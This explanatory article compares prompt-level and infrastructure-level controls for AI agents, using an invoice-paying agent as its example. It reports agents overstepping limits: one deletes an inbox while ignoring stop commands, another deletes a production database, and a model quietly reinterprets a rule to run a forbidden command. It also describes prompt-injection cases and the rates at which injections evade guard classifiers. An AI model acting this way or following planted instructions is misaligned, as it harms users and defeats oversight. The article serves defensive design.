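# Enforcing AI agent behaviour: application controls and infrastructure controls compared

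## What an AI agent is and where its actions can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent can act on its own mistake by sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. Whoever deploys one therefore needs a way to keep it within the rules.

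A company can limit an agent's actions at two layers. The application layer is the prompt (the text the model receives), the agent's own code and the framework hooks that run with it. The infrastructure layer is the operating system, the network, the credentials, the gateways and the permissions on databases and other resources. Limits at this layer apply even if the agent ignores its instructions. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much to rely on each layer. Some would put most of the effort into a model that follows its instructions and into filters on what it does. Others expect any model to break a rule eventually and want the limits outside its control. A company can do both, so the disagreement is mostly about which rules each layer can safely enforce.

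### An accounts agent

Suppose a company runs an agent in its accounts department. The agent reads suppliers' emails, looks up invoices in a database and calls `pay_invoice`, a function that moves money. It has four rules:

- Pay only accounts on the supplier register.
- Get a person's approval for any payment above $10,000.
- Leave production records unchanged. These are the live data the company runs on, and the supplier register is one of them.
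- Write letters that do not mislead.

While processing an invoice for $8,400, the agent does not find the supplier's account number and invents one. On another day, it receives an email, apparently from a supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to update the bank details before it pays. Only the email involves an attacker, and it is hard to identify as fraud because suppliers do change banks and an honest email would read much the same.

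### From the prompt to the bank

A payment passes through several programs before any money moves, and each is a place where somebody can put a control.

It starts in the harness, the program around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role that sets its priority. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The prompt also includes descriptions of the available tools. For the accounts agent, the list would hold the four rules, a description of `pay_invoice` and a request to clear the day's invoices. The controls at this step are the wording of the rules and the choice of tools to offer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a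 tool server tailor its list to the caller's credentials, so the server can leave out `pay_invoice` for an agent without payment rights. The server still has to refuse the call if the agent guesses the tool's name.

Software then turns the whole list into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. Training acts at this step, since it shapes which replies are likely. So can a guard model, a second model or classifier that judges the agent's input, output or proposed action. In MCP's format, minus some bookkeeping fields, the call would look like this:

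```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice_id": "INV-2207",
      "account": "4011822917",
      "amount": 8400
    }
  }
}
```

These lines don't show where the account number came from. The request would be the same whether the agent copied it from the register, took it from an email or made it up.

The call does nothing until the harness decides to run it. Joshi (2026) treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions that draws mainly on a harness he built. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what can happen at this point: permission checks, policy rules, validation of the arguments, or an approval gate, where the action waits for a person to allow it. Once the tool has run, the harness can clean up the output or verify the result. Developers often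 attach such checks as hooks. *SemaClaw* (2026) defines a hook as a piece of code registered against an event, such as "before a tool runs", that can inspect, change or block the call. For the accounts agent, a few lines of code would be enough to compare the amount with 10,000 and pause for approval.

An operator may place a gateway, a proxy that all calls pass through, between the harness and the tool server. Security engineers call any place that intercepts an action a policy enforcement point, and the component that returns the verdict a policy decision point. The gateway can check calls with ordinary code or a guard model. In MCP, a tool's author can mark a parameter, such as the amount, so that its value is also sent in a header that a proxy can read without parsing the request.

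The tool server carries out the call, usually with its own credentials. MCP's specification requires servers to validate inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. For clients, it only recommends measures such as asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and logging tool use. This difference matters because a harness may leave control of external tools entirely to their servers. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own guardrails. If `pay_invoice` came from such a server, the server would be a natural place to look up the account in the supplier register.

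The last place an action can be checked is the resource itself. The database checks whether the account the tool server logs in with may read or write a given table, and the bank may have its own limits. Neither receives the prompt or the supplier's email.

The result then returns to the harness, which appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a final message. In Codex, each new prompt contains all of the previous one until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a summary. An email the agent read at its third step can therefore still be in the prompt at its thirtieth, when the agent calls `pay_invoice`.

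### Invented arguments

The invented account number is a hallucination, a false or made-up statement or tool-call argument that the model produces without any attacker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model makes instead of admitting uncertainty, and argues that training and evaluation encourage them by rewarding guesses. A guess that would be a wrong sentence in a chat can become a value in an agent's tool call. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, treats this as a separate kind of error, in which the agent invents IDs, names, timestamps or web addresses that neither the user's input nor the record of the task supports.

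Such errors can pass unnoticed. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory analytics agent that was asked about defects at a bonding station. The agent made up a plausible identifier, the query returned no rows, and the agent concluded that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled follow-up with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers. The sample was small and the tools accepted any string, so this rate is weak evidence of how often a stronger model with stricter tools would do this. Such a model can still fail in the same way, however.

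Most invented arguments are probably less dangerous than that. *StateMirror* (2026) confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls by coding agents, more than 85% of which rested on false assumptions about files or about names in Python code. A call to open a missing file normally produces an error, and the agent can try again. When agents recovered, they took a median of three steps before a properly grounded retry, but in 30% of episodes they never retried the call. A payment to an invented account number, however, produces an error only if no account has that number.

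Checking the form of the call does not help much here. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) proposes comparing every call with a registry of real tools and their declared parameters. This catches a made-up function or an argument that no tool declares, but Iyer acknowledges that it cannot catch a wrong value that has the right form. A wrong account number with the correct number of digits would pass this check, so somebody has to compare the number with the register.

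### Planted instructions

The email about the new bank is an attempt at prompt injection, where the model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will find it. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Suppliers never talk to the accounts agent directly, so it is exposed to indirect injection.

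Both kinds work because the company's rules and the supplier's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, all processed by the same layers of the network, despite their very different authority. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can rule that attack out with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent. Because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

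Developers do mark the boundaries, with role tags around each item and warnings about outside content. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer evidence about why. They wrapped identical text in different role tags and trained classifiers to identify the tag from a model's internal activations. In real conversations, the classifiers identified text in the style of one role as that role even inside another role's tags, which suggests the model relied more on the text's style than on its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when measured role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

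Not every planted instruction works. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. When Ye and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent, ordinary injections succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except one, where the figure was 26%. Attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded much more often.

### Is the check deterministic, and can the agent get around it?

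People who compare controls often run two properties together. One is determinism. A deterministic check is a rule that ordinary code evaluates, and it gives the same answer for the same input; a model's judgement comes with no such guarantee. The other is independence, meaning that the agent can neither avoid the check nor alter it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, makes a related separation. She grades controls from "soft" (a model enforces the rule, with no guarantee of success) to "hard" (deterministic), and asks as a separate matter where in the system the control sits. All four combinations of determinism and independence exist:

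| | The agent can avoid or alter it | The agent cannot avoid or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not deterministic** | A prompt rule: "Pay only accounts on the supplier register" | A guard model at a gateway that judges each payment request |
| **Deterministic** | A code hook in the agent's own process that stops payments above $10,000 | A database permission that lets the agent's account read the register but not write to it |

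The prompt rule works only if the model follows it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and attributes one coding agent's deletion of a production database to it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts a program as a harness only if it has some control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A cap on the number of tool calls qualifies, but a log entry does not, because it has no effect on what the agent does.

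The code hook causes most of the confusion. It only checks calls that pass through it, but it looks like a firm barrier because it is ordinary code and returns the same verdict for the same call. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a script containing a forbidden command and later runs the script. The hook receives only a harmless-looking request to run a file. An agent that can write to the harness's settings may also be able to switch the hook off, so Joshi would keep saved permissions in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode.

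The guard model has the opposite strengths. If the network offers no other route to the payment service, every request has to pass the guard, whatever the agent does. But the guard is still a model, so its verdict can be wrong, and the email that misled the agent can mislead it too. Only the database permission both checks every request and avoids relying on a model's verdict. It approximates an ideal that security engineers have long called the reference monitor.

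A control's place in the table also depends on the rest of the system. If the accounts agent can't run commands or write files, and has only `pay_invoice` and a few read-only tools, it has no obvious way around the $10,000 hook. If the agent is given a second password with write access to the register, the database permission no longer confines it. Joshi describes a subtler case, in which a sandbox wraps the commands that a harness launches but not the file tools that run inside the harness, so those tools can open files the sandbox was supposed to hide. A deterministic control can also enforce a poor rule. For example, a limit on single payments will always let through two payments of $6,000 for the same invoice.

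Checks further from the model also have less information to work with. A hook in the harness can have the whole conversation, whereas a gateway may get only the request, and the database gets a login and a query. Zheng and colleagues criticise operating-system controls for governing access to resources rather than the actions that people's rules are about, and for returning bare error codes that confuse the agent. The lack of information matters most for the rule about misleading letters. Database permissions can't control a letter's wording, and a code hook can do little more than search it for particular phrases. Of the four controls in the table, only the prompt rule and the guard model can take account of what the letter means.

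## The case for instructing the model and filtering what it does

Enforcing the accounts agent's rule against misleading letters requires reading its letters. If the agent tells a supplier that an unapproved payment is on its way, only a reader who understands the letter and knows the invoice's status will notice. For an agent that writes hundreds of letters a day, that reader will usually be a model.

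Engineers who favour instructions and filters think many rules depend on what somebody meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's coding agent. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are lines of development in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects some by pattern and tries to delete them. If the user's credentials allow this, the server will do it. But the user may have meant just the copies on their own machine, and the only evidence of that is in the conversation.

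Instructions also take less work to set up than sandboxes. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sentence in a prompt takes a minute to write and can cover tools built later. Models have also become harder to mislead, so a company that relies on them may get a better control with each release. But Anthropic doesn't propose relying on the model alone. It ships a sandbox with Claude Code and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

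### Ranking instructions by their source

The simplest control is a rule in the system prompt. For the accounts agent, it might read: "Pay only accounts on the supplier register. If an account number is missing, stop and report it." The second sentence gives the model an alternative to guessing, though it doesn't protect against fraud.

Such a rule competes with everything else in the prompt, so developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the first training method to Wallace and colleagues, who defined three levels of authority in 2024. They generated artificial conversations in which instructions at different levels conflict, then trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher level. In such a conversation,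 the system prompt might tell the model to pay only registered accounts, while a line in an email tells it to pay a new one. The correct reply would deal with the invoice and ignore the line. The 2026 paper extends the scheme to five levels and treats violations at the top as more severe.

Models learn much the same lesson from ordinary training data, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), because it contains many conversations in which the assistant obeys its system prompt. A model therefore gives more weight to text tagged as a system or user message than to a tool's output. This helps only if the harness assigns the tags correctly. If the harness puts a supplier's email in a user message, the supplier gets a user's authority.

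Laboratories also train models on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model built to find prompt injections. OpenAI trained this model and a varied set of defending models against each other, and used it in training its production models. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that one of these production models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails a direct-injection benchmark one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, its frontier model four months earlier.

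Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect it better. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, then retrained a separate copy on each tool's successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the model trained on 7,132 successful attacks fell for up to 47.5% of new ones, while the model trained on 4,282 fell for up to 27.5%. The test had only 40 tasks, all chosen because the original model had failed them, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers suspect that the tool with the larger collection had mostly reworded a few tricks.

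The PIPETTE training method rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf prompt injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, although attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The retrained model finished slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% against 61.86%. Performance on ordinary tasks matters because an agent can also learn to resist injection by giving up whenever its data looks suspicious.

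### Marking text from outside

A company that buys its model can't retrain it so easily, but it can change how outside text looks, using a family of techniques called spotlighting. The harness might put a random delimiter before and after the supplier's email, insert an unusual character between all its words, or encode the whole email in, for example, Base64. In the system prompt, the company tells the model to treat text in this form as material to read, never as instructions to follow. An attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can make the email appear to end early, but if the harness inserts a character between all the words, a planted sentence still looks like part of the email.

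All of this relies on the model treating the marks as the developer intended. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that a model may not respect the separation in StruQ, a scheme that uses delimiters and special tokens to separate instructions from data, unless it has been fine-tuned on the scheme. The same paper finds only modest value in repeating the system prompt after the user's message, and none against indirect injection, the kind the accounts agent faces. Ye and colleagues' finding that models attend to a text's style as well as its tags suggests why marks alone offer only limited protection, though they take almost no effort to add.

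### Checking what goes in and what the agent does

A guard model can judge input, output and proposed actions. Claude Code's auto mode checks input and proposed actions, and Anthropic has published enough about it to show how its parts work together.

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode gives most of those decisions to a model. Calls that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes elsewhere on the machine go to an action classifier, which works in two stages:

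1. A quick pass produces a single token, yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking.
2. If the quick pass flags the call, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the tool results because they can contain planted instructions. The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside or disabling logs, along with exceptions and a description of which systems to trust. A company can edit the rules, exceptions and description in plain language.

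A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a web page appears to contain an injection, the probe adds a warning but still lets the agent read the page. Discarding the page instead can prevent the agent from finishing its task. In the PIPETTE tests, an agent protected by PromptGuard, a detector that discards every document it flags, blocked one attack slightly more often than PIPETTE did but completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

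When the action classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer alternative. After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

Anthropic first measured the system on its own employees' work:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
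|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", though 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In most of the misses that its staff examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. These errors count against the argument from meaning, because Anthropic wanted a model to judge consent, but they don't refute it, because a file permission could not have judged consent at all.

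By August 2026 Anthropic trusted the check enough to make it the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer guarding a live system might do better. But even though the filter misses some dangerous commands, the alternative is often a person who has stopped reading the requests.

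Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to try 72 indirect injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. That result is limited evidence for auto mode, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides a better test of what a filter adds. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, the equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex. The firm had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an independent researcher's targeted attack on auto mode later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample.

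### How much better models have become

The claim that models are improving has good support in the laboratories' own figures. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports results in the model's system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing. The following rates are for models using extended thinking:

| Test of indirect injection | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
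|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | not given |
| Coding, share of attempts that succeed | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, share of attempts that succeed | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser use, share of attempts that succeed | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 was only about two months old at the time. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with government institutes and model developers. It contains 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. Attacks on the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time on the same benchmark.

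The attack success rate depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With the safeguards on, that number fell to 4. The share of attempts matters more to a company that expects one clumsy attempt, and the share of scenarios to one that expects a persistent attacker. Success rates also vary with the type of work. Against Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in the coding test, but 29.7% succeeded in the browser.

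Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI scored the model at 99.99% against direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect ones, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The sixfold improvement OpenAI claimed for GPT-5.6 Sol was also on direct injection. When Anthropic tested that model on Gray Swan's indirect attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%, barely below its predecessor's 20.8%. A direct injection score is therefore very weak evidence of how safe the accounts agent is.

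Buyers can't directly compare the published numbers because companies report different things. When VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave results for four kinds of work and for repeated attempts on several of them, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Independent testing has begun to provide comparable results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The figure for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. The leading models are therefore getting better, but the model a company runs on its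 own servers may not be.

A model that resists attackers may also still disobey its instructions. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignores explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one case during internal use, the system prompt told a near-final version not to fetch web pages with shell commands. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule, called the result absurd and settled on a narrower reading that allowed the command, then used it without telling the user. No attacker was involved, so better defences against injection would not have prevented this. Such cases are rare, as Anthropic saw attempts to get round classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

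People disagree about whether such failures can ever become rare enough, and OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, accepts that prevention is impossible in general but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. His second point matters a good deal to a company choosing a model this year.

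### What happens when the prompt contains the policy

Most injection tests measure whether an outsider can take over an agent. A company also needs to know how well an agent follows the company's own rules when an ordinary-looking request would break one. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGym, a dataset for measuring this.

They started with simulated business applications, each with a database they could reset, and filled in rule templates to suit each one, producing rules such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500". The ten families of rule include limits on amounts, forbidden hours, backdating, access to other people's records and approval for large operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the attacker and wrote requests that would lead to a violation, along with harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 received each request without the policy and proposed tool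 calls, which the team ran to record their effects. For the test set, the team kept only cases that a code check could decide and a human reviewer had confirmed. Every violation uses a permitted tool, so banning tools isn't enough and a guard has to examine the arguments, the records involved or the context.

The final test has 1,070 "in-domain" episodes, from groups of applications that also appear in the training data, and 304 "out-of-domain" episodes from other groups. Half of each set are threats and the rest are benign. A threat counts as successful if even one violating call runs before something blocks it.

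| What applies the policy | Threat episodes with a violation (in / out of domain) | Benign episodes rejected (in / out of domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.50% / 99.34% | 0% / 0% |
| Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt | 14.77% / 13.16% | 8.79% / 9.21% |
| GPT-6-luna as a guard | 16.64% / 13.82% | 15.14% / 19.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard | 10.47% / 14.47% | 5.23% / 6.58% |
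| Clef-Flash as a guard | 13.46% / 10.53% | 12.15% / 13.16% |
| Guard trained on PolicyGym | 8.22% / 7.89% | 7.48% / 5.92% |

The result in the top row is expected, because the agent could not follow rules it had never seen. Putting the policy in the prompt removed about 85% of in-domain violations, which is a large effect for a few lines of text, but the agent also began to refuse about one in eleven harmless requests.

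The three guards in the middle of the table are frozen, meaning that the team did not train them on the policies. They let through between 10.47% and 16.64% of threats across the two sets, so adding a second model was not clearly better than instructing the first. Shang and colleagues also trained a guard from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, over ten rounds in which the attacker generated new requests and the guard learned from a mixture of cases, including its own mistakes. The trained guard had the lowest violation rate in the comparison. It sometimes marked a call as needing verification without blocking it. When the team counted those marks as blocks, in-domain violations fell to 2.99%, but rejected benign episodes rose to 12.52%.

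A company would normally both instruct the agent and guard it, but the table doesn't include that combination. If the agent and the guard made mistakes independently, violations would get through about 1.2% of the time (14.77% of 8.22%). Their mistakes would probably overlap, since both are language models reading the same policy, so 1.2% is probably too low.

An important limitation of PolicyGym as evidence for this view is that code could decide every rule in the test, because the team discarded the cases where it couldn't. The models were therefore tested on the kind of job that ordinary code does best, but the paper doesn't compare them with a complete set of code checks. It argues for a trained guard because companies often have plain-language policies that nobody has turned into code. That is reasonable, but PolicyGym can't show how well a guard would judge a misleading letter. The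 policies are also artificial, each violation is visible in a single call, and the guard's results come from one training run.

Microsoft published a similar, smaller test in April 2026. Its team gave a model safety rules in the prompt and sent it 60 requests, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. Microsoft reported a violation rate of 26.67%, which it describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, so about 12 of the 45. With so few cases, the true rate for requests like these could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 41%. The announcement doesn't name the model or give a rate for the same requests without the rules, so readers can't tell how much the rules helped. Microsoft was also introducing a governance toolkit that checks calls outside the model, and a poor result for prompts helped its case for the toolkit. The test supports Microsoft's conclusion that a prompt is not a security boundary,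 but not the stronger claim that prompts are useless, which PolicyGym's first two rows contradict.

### When nearly every call is honest

A filter's error rates are misleading on their own, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls and 100 of them are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 genuine alarms. It also flags 1% of 999,900 harmless calls, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

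95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

So more than 99% of the alarms from this seemingly excellent filter are false, and it still misses five of the 100 malicious calls. Catching all 100 would barely lower the share of false alarms, because harmless calls trigger nearly all the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless calls.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each alarm. If a person spends a minute reviewing each one, the company needs 168 hours of work, most of it spent confirming that nothing is wrong, and the reviewer will soon come to expect that. If an alarm deletes the document, the agent loses thousands of legitimate emails. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. This is probably the best answer supporters of filters have to the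 base-rate problem.

The company can also reduce the number of harmless calls that reach the filter. If 90% of the million calls only read data, and the company lets those through without a check, the same filter raises 999 false alarms. If all the malicious calls are among the remaining 10%, almost 9% of the alarms are real. Auto mode similarly skips searches and edits inside the project, and its second stage removes most of the remaining false alarms. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, a million checked calls would still produce about 4,000 false alarms.

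False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks, because a single one can interrupt the whole job. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per call, an agent that makes 15 calls has a 14% chance of triggering at least one. Shang and colleagues tested their trained guard on VIOLA, a collection of recorded runs by groups of agents, with about 15 calls per run. The guard blocked something in 12 of the 18 runs that had broken no rule. The sample is small, but an accounts department would soon switch off a guard that interrupted legitimate work this often.

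### Instructions and filters for the accounts agent

For the accounts agent, the company would put the four rules in the system prompt, tag emails as tool output, mark their text, and have a guard model review every payment, letter and change to a record.

The instructions would probably prevent many of the invented account numbers, particularly if the prompt tells the agent what to do when a number is missing. A guard built like auto mode's would help little with the rest, because it doesn't see the tool results and so can't distinguish a number the agent copied from the register from one it made up. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness and accepts it to keep planted text away from the classifier. The company running the agent could show the guard the register entry as well, but once it has fetched the entry, a line of code can compare the two numbers instead.

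The instruction hierarchy helps with half of the problem posed by the email about the new bank. A well-trained model should not follow "Update our details before you pay", because that instruction comes from a source with no authority. But the model still has to assess whether the claim "We have changed banks" is true. Marking the email as outside text doesn't settle that, and an input classifier that flagged every such email would mostly flag honest ones. An action classifier has a better chance of catching the change, because the user asked the agent to clear the day's invoices, and nothing in that request authorises changing a supplier's record. If the user had asked it to deal with the supplier's email, though, the same change might look like what the user wanted.

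The $10,000 rule resembles the amount limits in PolicyGym, where the best guard still missed about one violation in twelve, so few people on any side would leave it to a model. A guard is better suited to checking the letters. It could compare each draft with the invoice's payment history and look for claims that the history contradicts, such as a payment "on its way" that nobody has approved. It would miss some and flag some that are fine. A false alarm would only mean a redraft, and if the second draft failed too, the agent could leave the letter for someone in accounts to read.

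## The case for human approval of important actions

A company can also have a person approve the agent's riskier actions before they take effect. When the email about the new bank arrives, a clerk can ring the supplier on the number already on file. The clerk may also have information that the agent lacks, such as that the company is disputing the invoice or that the finance director has frozen payments for the week.

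Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give five reasons for keeping people in these decisions:

- Users' requests are imprecise, so a model that compares an action with the request is using a poor standard.
- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, where no model can find it, however capable.
- An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead a model that judges it.
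- A person who states a limit directly spares the software from having to infer it.
- Companies that build agents have mostly settled on human control. Of 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked.

The point about missing information will probably remain valid longest, since better models don't weaken it. The other points are weaker. A convincing email can mislead a clerk as well as a model. The main example of a directly stated limit, a rule about which folder an agent may read, supports written rules at least as much as it supports approvals. Industry practice has also moved away from human approval, as Claude Code now hands most approvals to a classifier by default.

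Requiring human approval also makes someone responsible for the decision. If a payment goes wrong, the company can ask the approver what they checked, and it can reserve the job for people with the training and authority to do it. An approver can also catch problems that a rule misses, because whoever writes the rule has to imagine the bad case in advance, while the approver only has to recognise it. This matters little for a badly worded draft, which can be corrected, but it matters more for a payment, because a bank often can't recover money from a fraudster's account.

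### Designing an approval gate

The first decision is which actions need human approval. Code can require it for certain tools, amounts or recipients, and a guard model can require it for any action that looks unusual. The best candidates are actions that are hard to reverse, since people can repair the others afterwards.

The approver then needs to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, people had approved a command without being able to tell its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. A raw `pay_invoice` call is also unclear because it shows an account number without the account holder's name. The gate should itself look up and show the supplier, the invoice and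 the registered account. If it showed the agent's explanation instead, the approver might be persuaded by an account that repeats the agent's mistake. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier for a similar reason.

Consent can cover one action or a whole class of them. An "always allow" button saves time, but Wang and colleagues note that each click widens what the agent may do, and only two of the 21 products they studied offered a way to narrow it again. Even without such a button, software can apply an approval too broadly. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated approval of one action as consent to a similar one later. For payments, an approval should cover one invoice, one account and one amount, and should work only once. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a payment and then change the account number.

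A refusal also needs a defined scope. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the user couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse an action and to rule out an entire approach. For example, if a clerk refuses a $12,000 payment, the system should block any payment of that invoice, so that the agent can't pay it in two halves.

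If nobody answers a request to approve a payment, the gate should fail closed, so the payment doesn't go out. For reversible actions, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it. Claude Code takes the cautious option when it runs unattended and shuts down after repeated blocks, since there is nobody to ask.

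### A question the agent asks, or a hold it cannot skip

None of these choices help if the agent acts without asking for approval. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes her post, in which she describes telling it to "Confirm before acting" and watching it "speedrun" the deletions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that it also ignored repeated commands to stop.

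Yue's explanation appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The set-up had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space, and her instruction was lost. She acknowledged that she might have missed something, but her diagnosis is plausible because many harnesses replace a long conversation with a summary. It also shows how a short test can give false confidence in this kind of gate.

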